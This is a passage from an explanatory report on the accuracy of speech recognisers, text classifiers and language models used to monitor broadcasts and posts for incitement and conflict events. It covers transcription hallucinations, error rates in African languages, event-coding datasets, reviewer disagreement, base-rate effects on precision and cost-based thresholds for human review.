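On the radio, even the 30-hour recogniser was wrong about nearly half of the clips it flagged. The audio may not explain the whole drop in precision from 97.6%, because the two tests also used different keywords. For the clean Swahili test, the researchers picked 36 words at random from those that appeared at least ten times. For the radio, they used 14 words that local experts considered inflammatory, such as *mende* (cockroaches) and *panga* (machete). If people say the radio keywords less often, precision would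 fall even if the recogniser worked equally well.

The selection of clips also favoured matching by sound. The researchers took that method's 100 closest matches but a random 100 of the clips each recogniser flagged, because the recognisers gave no confidence scores for individual words. The result therefore doesn't establish that matching by sound is better than an hour of training, but it does show that an agency could start searching broadcasts in a new language with very little preparation.

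Nobody listened to the clips the systems did not select, so the radio test did not measure recall. If recall on the radio fell as far as precision did, the systems would have missed much of what the researchers were looking for. The native speaker also judged only whether a clip contained the keyword, not whether the person on air was inciting anyone.

The automatic filter missed some music, which appeared in 30 of the 30-hour recogniser's 100 clips. Not all of these were false alarms, because some of the singers did sing a keyword. A reviewer can tell whether a clip is a false alarm in seconds by playing it. Someone reading the transcript sees only the keyword, perhaps surrounded by garbled words, and may blame the garbling on a poor phone line.

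### Text that nobody spoke

Some recognisers produce whole sentences when nobody is speaking. Whisper is the best-documented case. It predicts each piece of text from the audio and the text so far. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when the audio offers little evidence, Whisper relies mainly on the preceding text and continues with something fluent. Over music, for example, it may write "thank you for watching".

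In the 2024 study *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues measured how often a speech recogniser invents text. They used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder. According to Zolkepli's summary, about 1% of transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of those, 38% were potentially harmful, for instance because they described violence. Invented text was more common when speakers paused for longer.

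The 1% figure is a poor guide to radio, which has long stretches without speech. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3, a version from late 2023, on 600 music clips and 42 silent clips. It produced words for 97% of the music clips and 62% of the silent ones. The test did not include the speech detector that operators can put in front of the model to remove music and silence.

Other researchers have reported very different rates for the same model. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found invented text for 87% of their recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test that found 40%. The tests used different sounds, settings and definitions of an error. Some researchers count a lone full stop as an error,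 while others count only words. An operator cannot use any of these rates to predict the rate for a particular station.

Newer recognisers have this problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25% to 29% of recordings that should have yielded none. Whisper also remains popular. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads a month of its large-v3 model, eight times as many as its nearest open rival had.

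Standard tests can miss the problem because their recordings contain little except speech. Zolkepli found failures in 0.4% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos already cut down to speech, and in 55% of clips from a collection of uncut YouTube audio. A live radio stream is probably more like the uncut audio, unless the operator removes the music first.

One remedy is to delete phrases that Whisper is known to invent. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) provides a list for this purpose. But such a filter would also delete those phrases when a presenter really said them. Another option is to change the model. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal signals and reduced the share of recordings without speech that produced invented text from 87% to 27%, but the change made Whisper slightly less accurate on real speech.

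Training a recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that produced words for only 17% of silent clips, but it correctly transcribed only 41% of a set of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the standard model. Most operators with reviewers should prefer invented text to missed speech, for the same reason that they prefer a low threshold. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both recordings without speech and recordings of people saying the phrases it tends to invent. The best resulting model produced words for 2% of silent clips and transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases correctly, but it still produced words for nearly half of the other recordings without voices.

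*Calm-Whisper* (2025) suggests that reviewers can usually recognise invented text when it appears within real speech. That is surely true of loops, in which a recogniser repeats itself. In one recording in Soga, a Ugandan language, a small Whisper model wrote "emiti" more than 100 times. It is also true of "thank you for watching" in the middle of a radio bulletin. But an invented "please do not drink the water" fits naturally into a discussion of cholera, and reviewers need the audio to detect it.

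### How accurate are recognisers now?

Speech recognisers have improved greatly for some African languages and much less for others. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 recognisers on 39 African languages. The best Omnilingual models had a median word error rate of 32% to 34%, while Whisper large-v3 reached 98%. An agency that gave up on speech recognition for its language after trying Whisper should therefore try a newer recogniser.

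Keren and colleagues report that Omnilingual achieved a character error rate of 10% or less in 78% of the 1,570 languages they analysed. It did so in only 36% of languages with under ten hours of transcribed training speech.

Olufemi and colleagues used WAXAL, an existing collection of recordings in which people spoke spontaneously about pictures. They compared the largest Omnilingual model, as released, with a smaller one that they trained further on each language. These are some of the word error rates:

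| Language | Largest model, as released | Smaller model, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Malagasy | 21.8% | 11.7% |
| Lingala | 35.3% | 30.1% |
| Acholi | 60.7% | 33.1% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 36.6% |
| Ikposo | 84.3% | 69.2% |

In 2017 the Ugandan radio system got only about half of Luganda words right, but recognisers can now do better. Recognition of Acholi has changed less. The 2017 system got about 60% of Acholi words right on real radio, which is better than the largest Omnilingual model did on spoken picture descriptions without further training. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ, but a new general-purpose recogniser will not necessarily beat an older one built for local broadcasts.

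Further training requires transcribed speech, about 26 hours for Acholi. An agency short of time can instead give one version of Omnilingual a few transcribed recordings as examples. With ten recordings, its word error rate in Acholi was 46%, compared with 33% after full training.

The 11% for Luganda may not carry over to radio. The extra training on picture descriptions made the model much better at transcribing them but worse at transcribing read speech. When Olufemi and colleagues tested it on people reading sentences aloud, its word error rate was 51%, up from 44% before the training. Phone-in programmes don't closely resemble either kind of speech.

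Some of Awobade and colleagues' recordings came from podcasts and interviews, which are closer to broadcast conditions. In their tests, one Omnilingual model had a word error rate of 8% in Swahili and 42% in Luganda. They warn that some of the low error rates may reflect overlap between the test recordings and the models' training data.

The Swahili result suggests that the 52% precision on Kenyan radio is out of date. The 30-hour recogniser in the radio experiment had a word error rate of 9% on clean read speech, and Omnilingual now has a slightly lower rate on conversation without extra training. Repeating the radio test would probably produce fewer false keyword detections, though music could still cause errors.

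The older results remain a better guide for Bambara, one of the languages covered by the UN's radio monitoring in Mali. The best system in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) had a word error rate of 47.5%, close to the Ugandan system's rate for Luganda nine years earlier. Bambara transcripts are still likely to be good enough to search, but not to rely on without the audio.

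## What do text classifiers and language models get wrong?

Even a perfect transcript does not settle what the speaker meant. A keyword filter matches words and ignores their context. A classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of words usually go with a category. A language model can take a whole passage into account and apply written instructions, so it avoids many but not all of a keyword filter's mistakes.

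Suppose an agency monitors a phone-in for incitement, and "cockroaches" is one of its keywords. The recogniser transcribes all four of these invented remarks correctly.

| Remark | What the caller is doing | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic kitchen is full of cockroaches." | Complaining about insects | False alarm from a filter |
| "He called us cockroaches on air, and he should resign." | Condemning an insult | False alarm from a filter, and perhaps from a classifier |
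| "We will sweep the yard before election day." | Threatening a group in a phrase that locals recognise | Miss |
| "Such good neighbours, they only burned half the market." | Accusing a group, sarcastically | Miss, if the software takes it for praise |

A reviewer who speaks the language could reject the first two in seconds. The threat to "sweep the yard" contains nothing to search for, and only someone from the area would know what it means. Once a reviewer explains the phrase, the agency can add it to the list. But the filter will then also catch callers who are talking about actual sweeping, and speakers can switch to a new phrase.

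### Idiom, translation and dialect

The Ugandan team could block a known idiom, such as the Luganda phrase for enjoying oneself, by adding it to the exclusion list. A language model shouldn't need a list to interpret "a flood of accusations" correctly, because English text is full of similar phrases, but it has been trained on much less Acholi or Lugbara.

Translation can cause false matches even when every word is right. The Ugandan team found that the Acholi phrase for "refugee" also matches talk of runners and of problems in general. An agency that has a language model translate its English keywords is relying on one of the model's weaker skills. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that translation, especially into African languages, was harder for models than the other six tasks it covered. Having a native speaker write the keyword list is safer.

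Translating the results can be just as confusing. In Somalia, Hidalgo-Sanchis's team collected 4,225 public Facebook posts from 2017 that contained *dagaal*, the Somali word for war, and software listed the words most associated with it. In English, the list included "mosque" and "opposition", but also "shed", "moods" and "he is sick". A reader who sees only the English can't tell whether "shed" is a building or part of a phrase about shedding blood. Translation also removed the emoticons, which may be the only sign that a writer was joking. In one case, a mistranslated post led police to arrest the man who wrote it.

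Dialect causes similar trouble within a single language. *Ensuring the Inclusive Use of Natural Language Processing* (Luccioni, Hoffmann Pham and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Arabic, whose regional variants are hard to represent with standard language models. A classifier trained on formal Arabic might miss a local insult, or flag rough banter between friends. People also mix languages within a sentence. For Senegal, researchers built a model to detect abuse in tweets that mix Wolof and French. They trained it on nearly 145,000 tweets and tested it on more than 2,000, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026). Few aid agencies could collect that much text for each pair of languages their listeners mix.

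### Sarcasm and loaded wording

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. The model classed "Keep up the good work, losers" as not hateful, and 102 of its errors in English involved sarcastic or veiled remarks. Newer models would probably get that example right, but sarcasm often depends on who is speaking and on recent events, and a short clip may include neither. A model that reads only a transcript also misses the speaker's tone, which a reviewer can hear by playing the clip.

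Loaded language can change a model's answer even when the events described are the same. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had six models sort short descriptions of violence and unrest in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, riots and violence against civilians. The researchers then added loaded phrases to some descriptions and ran the models again.

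In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed the category in 21% of 114 trials, and adding "using excessive force" changed it in 19%. Neutral edits changed it in 4%. The same phrases had no clear effect in Cameroon, where even neutral edits changed 12% of answers. The largest change, 67% after adding "violating human rights", comes from only six trials.

Some of these changes may be reasonable, since calling an attack "unprovoked" suggests that the victims weren't fighting. But if two partisan stations reported the same clash in different words, the software could record a battle from one and an attack on civilians from the other.

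### New names and changed facts

VERDAD's model flagged a true statement about the 2024 US election as false because its builders had not yet added the result to the prompt. A model that can look things up may avoid this mistake if it searches and finds a reliable source.

New words are a related problem. Luccioni and colleagues point out that models trained before COVID-19 may not handle the vocabulary that came with it. In conflict monitoring, new words are often the names of armed groups. For *LEMONADE*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on news articles from January to March 2024 and tested them on articles from the following ten months. About 44% of the groups and other participants in the later articles had not appeared in the earlier ones.

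They scored the models with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The best trained model had an F1 of 84.5% at identifying participants that had appeared in its training articles and 12.6% at identifying new ones. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, was not trained on those articles but could search a database of descriptions, and it scored 49% on the participants that had appeared in them and 20% on the new ones. Both systems are therefore weakest at the task that matters to a monitoring team that wants early warning of a new militia.

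Another way to find false claims is to look for the habits of people who spread them. Hidalgo-Sanchis's team found that fake posts on Somali Facebook were almost a page long, mentioned senior officials and usually contained the words *sir* ("secret") and *culus* ("big"). Three or four accounts would publish the same text up to 20 times within a minute or two. Software can detect these patterns without knowing anything about Somali politics. But the patterns don't show whether a claim is true, and a propagandist who learns about them can write shorter posts to avoid detection.

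### How well do language models detect harmful speech?

In English, GPT-3.5 Turbo had 87% precision and 87% recall on the hate speech test that included "Keep up the good work, losers". Its F1 score in Spanish was 85%. A current model would probably score higher, but these figures come from widely used languages with plenty of training text.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) compared Claude with models based on Llama in English, French and Greek. Claude had better precision and recall in English and French. In Greek, Claude found more of the hate speech, but the Greek model KriKri had higher precision. Both had lower precision in Greek than in the other languages because they tended to flag too much.

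An operator that monitors all three languages could easily misread the results, because Greek stations would have more items flagged even if they broadcast no more hate speech than French ones. Reviewers of Greek would also spend more of their time rejecting false alarms. Claude would suit an operator with enough Greek reviewers to do that, and KriKri would suit one with too few.

Performance also varies widely among African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* describes one test in which Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Wolof was among the languages with the weakest results across the report's tests. Good topic results in Swahili don't establish that a model can detect incitement there, because recognising that a text threatens someone is harder than recognising that it is about politics.

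Involving people who know the local arguments can improve a classifier. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026) worked with peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan, who helped define the problem, label the examples and check the results. Together they built a classifier for polarising posts in Kenya and another for hate speech in Sudan. The researchers report that the collaboration reduced errors caused by cultural nuance. People with local knowledge had to do a lot of work before the software flagged anything.

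### How machines count protests

For decades, researchers have been comparing machine and human readers in conflict-event data, which records who did what to whom, where and when. Two of the best-known automatic systems are GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) and ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System).

Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) described and tested two systems that code events from news reports, GDELT and ICEWS, in a paper in *Science*. The software divides each sentence of a report into a subject, a verb and an object, then looks up the action in a list of categories. A sentence about John Kerry complaining of Russia's support for Syria's president, for example, would become "US government / disapprove / Russian government". GDELT did this by matching text against dictionaries of patterns, while ICEWS had recently begun to use machine learning.

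The software handles one sentence at a time, so it often can't tell a new event from an old one. An article on the anniversary of a protest may add the old protest to the database as a new one. Wang and colleagues examined GDELT's protest records up to July 2014 to find out how often such errors happened.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Protest records in GDELT | 431,549 |
| Records with a valid link to the source | 344,481 |
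| Unique records left after filtering by keyword and date | 113,932 |
| Share of those that referred to actual protests | 49.5% |

The researchers put the share of valid links that indicated a true protest at 21%. This doesn't quite fit their other figures, since 49.5% of 113,932 is about 16% of the valid links. Either way, around four in five valid links did not lead to a distinct, real protest. A classifier did most of this sorting, but they got a similar result from 1,000 records that people had coded.

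ICEWS did better, with about 80% of its records that passed a keyword filter being about protests. Up to a fifth of its records were duplicates, but neither system was designed to remove them, and some users treat repeated reports as a sign that an event is important.

Wang and colleagues also compared protest counts in Latin America from two automatic systems, GDELT and ICEWS, with a hand-coded dataset. The correlation with the hand-coded counts was 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS, where 1 would mean that the counts rose and fell exactly together. The two systems had a correlation of only 0.32 with each other. Part of the gap may reflect different purposes, because the developers of ICEWS were interested in dealings between states and the hand-coders in local protests. Agreement was better over weeks or months, and during large surges such as the one in Venezuela in early 2014. A user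 could therefore have noticed a wave of unrest in these systems but should not have trusted an individual record.

According to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), GDELT still creates several rows for each news event, one for each pair of participants and each type of action, so counting rows greatly overestimates coverage. GDELT also underrepresents local-language reporting from sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues needed translation, classification and human coding to get usable protest data from GDELT for six European countries. They say much of this work is invisible to people who see only the size of the finished dataset.

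### How ACLED's researchers do it

Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit, relies on people to code events. According to its description of its standards, it publishes more than 375,000 events a year, from over 5,000 sources in more than 100 languages. Its chief executive, Clionadh Raleigh, said in Trumanitarian's *Data Deification* that it had about 250 staff. That is roughly 1,500 published events per employee each year, or about 30 a week. The average for coders must be higher, since the 250 includes managers and other staff.

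Each week, researchers who know the region and its languages go through a list of sources. They record the type of event, the participants, the place and any deaths, and write a short note in English. For difficult cases, they may consult outside experts. Semnani and colleagues, some of whom work at ACLED, describe the three reviews that follow:

1. Another researcher who knows the region checks the record.
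2. A regional manager checks it, mainly by reading the English note.
3. A central team checks it against records from other regions, again using the English note.

The later reviews are good at catching a researcher who applies the rules differently from colleagues. They are less likely to catch a researcher who misunderstood the original article, because the English note will contain the same mistake. The first reviewer is best placed to find that mistake.

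ACLED's quality team audited 1,265 randomly chosen events and found 5 with the wrong event type, 32 with missing participants, 12 with inaccurate locations and 30 with other problems. If no event appears twice in those counts, about 6% had an error. The error rate per piece of information was under 1%. The auditors checked whether the researchers had followed ACLED's codebook, its manual of definitions and rules, so the result can't be compared directly with GDELT's 21% and doesn't measure how many events ACLED missed.

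ACLED itself now uses software to gather material from selected sources and tag events, its head of data collection said in a November 2025 talk described in Hart's *Assessing Challenges*. The speaker added that ACLED had adjusted its quality checks so that it could publish sooner, and listed cost, slow delivery and competition from AI-made datasets among the pressures on the organisation. ACLED says that AI can't replicate its work, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

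### Can language models replace the coders?

Semnani and colleagues gave models news articles that ACLED had coded and asked them to classify the main event in each as one of 25 types. Because every article had one correct answer, the scores below are the share of articles each system classified correctly.

| Language | Test articles | Always guessing the commonest type | GPT-4o | Best model trained on ACLED's coding |
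|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 31.0% | 72.2% | 82.0% |
| Arabic | 500 | 15.8% | 73.8% | 82.8% |
| Burmese | 500 | 19.0% | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| Somali | 358 | 49.4% | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| Korean | 500 | 98.8% | 85.6% | 99.6% |

GPT-4o seems to do better in Somali than in English, but the Somali articles covered a narrower range of events. The Korean result is even more misleading, because nearly all the Korean articles were about peaceful protests, and a program that gave every article that label would have scored higher than GPT-4o. Readers can't use these figures to rank languages unless they know what the articles were about.

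Smaller models were much less reliable. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama got only 24% right in Somali, about half what it would have scored by always guessing the most common type. This matters to agencies that want to run a cheap model on their own computers.

GPT-4o's overall F1 score fell to 58% when it also had to identify the participants, the place and other details, while the best trained model reached 78%. Semnani and colleagues concluded that the best models could perhaps "augment (but not replace)" manual monitoring in many languages, though not yet in Somali or Burmese. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) similarly found that language models helped human coders but did not work well independently. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and newer models may well perform better.

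Muki and Owolabi's test from West Africa used 1,000 events from each country. It gives precision and recall separately, each averaged across the six categories.

| Model | Cameroon: precision / recall | Nigeria: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.0% / 67.2% | 73.0% / 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1% / 65.4% | 79.7% / 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% / 75.2% | 73.5% / 66.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 49.9% / 67.1% | 74.1% / 58.3% |
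| AfroConfliBERT | 93.5% / 94.2% | 96.4% / 97.8% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 93.8% / 96.0% | 94.3% / 98.3% |

The first four are small general models. Muki and Owolabi made the last two, which perform much better, by training existing models on about 81,000 African events from ACLED. However, all six models worked from ACLED's notes, not the original news. A researcher who has decided that an event was a battle will probably describe it as one in the note, so a model trained on thousands of such notes has an easier task than someone classifying a raw radio transcript.

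The general models' errors were also biased. In Cameroon, Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles as violence against civilians, but labelled none of the 362 cases of violence against civilians as battles. An organisation that relied on it would have reported too many attacks on civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise violence against civilians when state forces were responsible than when other groups were.

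Muki and Owolabi also found that every model, including the two they had trained, used the label less often for state forces. State forces may have committed fewer of the attacks in the data, so this isn't necessarily bias. Mistral's gap is stronger evidence of bias because it covers only events that ACLED had already classed as violence against civilians.

### Following a codebook

Coding rules often depend on details that a keyword search would ignore. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike. Announcing the strike should be coded as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding.

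A study by He and colleagues tested four small open models on 1,033 examples. Given only the names of the 15 categories, the models had an average F1 score of 0.46. Short definitions raised it to 0.57, and adding examples and rules for confusing cases raised it to 0.63. An older system with hand-written rules for such distinctions scored 0.82. The language models scored around 0.9 on the simpler task of telling conflict from cooperation.

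The researchers then reversed the order of the codebook's entries without rewording the definitions, and 21% of the models' answers changed on a sample of 312 examples. A person would be unlikely to change that many answers because the entries were in a different order.

VERDAD's prompt is also a long list of definitions and examples. If its models were as sensitive to order as these small ones, moving a section could change which clips reach the reviewers. Larger models may be less sensitive, but an operator can test this cheaply by shuffling the prompt's sections and counting how many flags change.

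### What if the reviewers disagree?

All these scores compare the software's labels with labels that people chose, and qualified people can label the same text differently. Software that copied one coder perfectly would get a lower score against the labels of a second coder who sometimes disagreed with the first.

An invented example shows the effect on precision. Software flags 100 posts as incitement, and two experienced reviewers, Amina and Joseph, judge them separately.

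| | Joseph: incitement | Joseph: not incitement |
|---|---|---|
| Amina: incitement | 30 | 15 |
| Amina: not incitement | 5 | 50 |

For the same software and the same posts, precision is 45% by Amina's judgement and 35% by Joseph's. It is 30% if the operator counts only posts that both reviewers consider incitement, and 50% if the operator counts posts that at least one of them does.

Joseph and Amina will settle some of the 20 disputed posts by talking them over. Joseph may not have known a piece of local slang, or Amina may have missed that the writer was quoting someone. They will still disagree about other posts when both know all the facts. The dispute may be about whether a bitter joke encourages violence, or whether someone who repeats a slur to report it is also spreading it. In conflict data, calling a clash a battle implies that both sides were fighting, and the two sides may disagree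 about that.

A codebook settles these cases by convention. Under the rules He and colleagues used, peacekeepers sent to help a country count as aid, not as a military mobilisation. Coders can apply that rule consistently, but people who regard the peacekeepers as occupiers would reject it. ACLED's managers and central team also make its researchers more consistent with one another. This consistency helps when comparing countries, but it can't prove that a disputed category is right.

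The choice of reviewers matters for the same reason. The peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan helped decide what counted as polarisation or hate speech, and a different group might have defined them differently. A classifier trained on their labels will reproduce their judgements, and will be scored as accurate for doing so if it is tested against those labels.

An operator therefore has to choose a rule for disputed items, and the best rule depends on the consequences of a flag. One reviewer's vote could be enough if a flag only means that someone will listen to the next programme more closely. If a station could lose its licence, the operator might require both reviewers to agree and record the posts on which they disagreed.

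## Why are most alerts false, and which ones should a person check?

Most alerts, or flagged items, are false because relevant items are rare. Even if software judges 98% of irrelevant clips correctly, the 2% it wrongly flags can far outnumber the relevant clips it flags.

Suppose a monitoring service collects 100,000 clips a day, 100 of which concern an outbreak. Its software flags 90% of the relevant clips (its recall) and 2% of the irrelevant ones (its false alarm rate).

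| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged clips are relevant, a precision of 4.3%. The Ugandan radio system had about the same precision, as 96% of its matches were not relevant. Checking all the flagged clips at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours. A supplier could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 2%, and a buyer might take that to mean that 2% of alerts are false, when in this example 96% are.

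### How rarity lowers precision

Precision depends on prevalence, recall and the false alarm rate:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

In the example, true alerts make up 0.1% × 90% = 0.09% of all clips, and false alarms make up 99.9% × 2% = 1.998%. The next table keeps the software the same and changes only the number of relevant clips.

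| Relevant clips in 100,000 | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |

A developer who tested this software on a collection in which half the clips were relevant would measure 98% precision. Such balanced collections are common. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested content moderation models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, so that a model could not score well by flagging everything. This balance is sensible for comparing models, but an operator cannot expect the same precision on a live stream. Hu also reports each model's false alarm and miss rates, which an operator can put into the formula with a more realistic prevalence.

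Developers often report a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that prevalence affects precision but not summaries of this curve. A system with an excellent curve can therefore have very low precision when the events it looks for are rare.

A test on South African news, described in *Fast ASR-free and almost zero-resource keyword spotting using DTW and CNNs*, shows the same effect with real keyword counts. The software had higher recall and a lower false alarm rate for "HIV" than for "government". But only 1.3% of its "HIV" alerts were correct, compared with 7.5% for "government", because "government" came up seven times as often.

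Precision also changes with the news. When cholera breaks out, more people talk about it, so a larger share of alerts is relevant even if the software hasn't changed. In a quiet month, all the alerts may be false.

People tend to overlook prevalence when they reason in percentages. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) recommends using counts instead. It gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives 5% of healthy people a positive result. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people will test positive along with the one who is ill, so about 2% of positive results are correct.

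### How good would the software have to be?

It is easier to answer this with odds:

odds that an alert is relevant = odds that any item is relevant × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

In the clip example, the odds that a clip is relevant start at 1 to 999. An alert multiplies those odds by 45, which is the 90% recall divided by the 2% false-positive rate. The odds become 45 to 999, so 4.3% of alerts are relevant. For half of the alerts to be relevant, an alert would have to multiply the odds by 999. At 90% recall, the software could then flag only about one in 1,100 irrelevant clips.

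Few detectors are that selective. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for software that detects intrusions into computer networks. Erbacher (2022) reported in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of about one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000.

The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false alarm rate. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies it to the tools US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. Where police re-arrest 3% of defendants for a violent offence, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time. Published evidence suggests current tools achieve between 2 and 6. At 6, about 16% of the labels would be right.

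Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores cannot improve the ratio. If a developer turns every 0.9 into 0.6 and adjusts the others to keep the same order, the same items stay at the top. Better precision at the same recall requires information that separates relevant items from irrelevant ones, such as the original audio or a second source.

Closer monitoring can lower precision. In Pollanen's simplified model, the police record more risk factors for one group than for another, although both are equally violent. More harmless people in the first group then cross the threshold, so the tool is wrong about that group more often. Something similar could happen to a community if a security body watches its radio stations especially closely and uses software that counts earlier flags as evidence.

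### What a higher threshold saves and loses

Suppose the service raises its threshold, so that recall falls to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.5%. The software now flags about 570 clips, 70 of them relevant. Precision rises to 12%, and checking takes under five hours instead of 17. But the service misses 30 relevant clips a day, 20 more than before.

To decide whether the lower threshold is worth the extra review time, the operator should look only at the clips between the two thresholds. There are about 1,518 of them, and 20 are relevant, so reviewers play 76 extra clips, which takes 38 minutes, for each extra relevant one. That would probably be worthwhile for a health authority looking for the first sign of an outbreak, but it might not be for a researcher who wants a general idea of what callers discuss.

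Another option is to have a second program check the flagged clips. If it kept 90% of the relevant ones and 5% of the others, reviewers would receive 81 relevant clips and about 100 false alarms. They would need an hour and a half to check them and would miss fewer relevant clips than with the higher threshold. The calculation assumes that the second program's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, which is unlikely if both read the same faulty transcript.

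### When to discard, act or review

Some operators also let software act without review, for example by removing a post. They can then discard each item, act on it immediately or send it to a reviewer. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out how to choose among these options at the lowest average cost. Engineers call this classification with a reject option, where "reject" means that the software leaves the decision to a reviewer.

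Let p be the chance that an item is relevant, c the cost of reviewing it, M the cost of missing a relevant item, and F the cost of acting on an irrelevant one. Correct decisions cost nothing beyond any review.

- Discarding the item costs pM on average, because it is a mistake only if the item is relevant.
- Acting without review costs (1 − p)F on average, because it is a mistake only if the item is irrelevant.
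- Reviewing costs c, provided that the reviewer always gets the answer right.

Discarding an item is cheaper than reviewing it when pM < c, or p < c/M. Acting on it without review is cheaper when (1 − p)F < c, or p > 1 − c/F. A person should check the items whose p falls between those two thresholds.

Chow's version treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a mistake costs 1 and a review costs 0.2, the operator should review every item with a p between 0.2 and 0.8, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. Later versions allow unequal costs. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives a general formula that reduces to c/M and 1 − c/F under the assumptions above.

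Suppose c = 1, M = 500 and F = 50. If a review takes 30 seconds, a miss is as bad as wasting about four hours of a reviewer's time, and a wrongful action is as bad as wasting 25 minutes. The operator should discard items with p below 1/500, or 0.2%, act without review on those with p above 1 − 1/50, or 98%, and review the rest. For an item with a 1% chance of being relevant, the expected loss is 5 from discarding, 49.5 from acting and 1 from reviewing.

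With these costs, the service with 100,000 clips should keep its lower threshold. The clips between its two thresholds have, on average, a 1.3% chance of being relevant, well above 0.2%. The clips below both thresholds have a chance of about 0.01%, so playing them all would not be worthwhile.

If wrongful actions are very costly, almost nothing is safe to act on without review:

| Cost of a wrongful action, in reviews | Act without review only if p is above |
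|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 99.98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

A cost of 50 might suit a wrong label in a database, while a wrongful arrest would be far down the table. It is also hard to establish that a score really means 99.98%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 5,000 such items is irrelevant, an operator would have to check about 15,000 of them without finding a mistake. Which items the operator should discard depends only on c and M, not on F, so software can be good enough to discard items long before it is good enough to act on them.

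Review can also be too expensive to be worthwhile. With M = 500 and F = 50, the two thresholds meet at about 9% when a review costs about 45. If it costs more than that, the operator should act on every alert above 9% and discard the rest. A review could cost that much if it meant sending an investigator to a village.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule requires scores that match true frequencies, so that about 2% of the items scored at 2% are relevant. Real scores often don't match. Hu found that all six general-purpose language models tested were overconfident. Fitting a single correction to each model reduced the error in its scores by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but did not change the order of the items. These were open models from around 2024, and newer ones may do better.

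Scores corrected on a balanced test set still need adjusting for how rare relevant items are in live use. When half the items are relevant, as in the test set, a score of 99% may mean odds of 99 to 1 that an item is relevant. If only one item in 1,000 is relevant in live use, the same score means odds of 99 to 999, or a 9% chance. An operator who used the thresholds above without this adjustment would act on such items without review and be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

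Scores can also be too coarse. Derner used the rule to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. One way to get a score was to ask a language model the question ten times and count the votes, but the votes were often unanimous. For two of the six model configurations, a system that used only the votes never carried out a clear instruction. Combining the votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved the problem. A monitoring team could have the same problem if it only asked a model whether each clip was incitement.

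An operator who does not trust the scores as probabilities can try many pairs of thresholds on labelled items and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes such methods, including one that caps the share of items sent to review.

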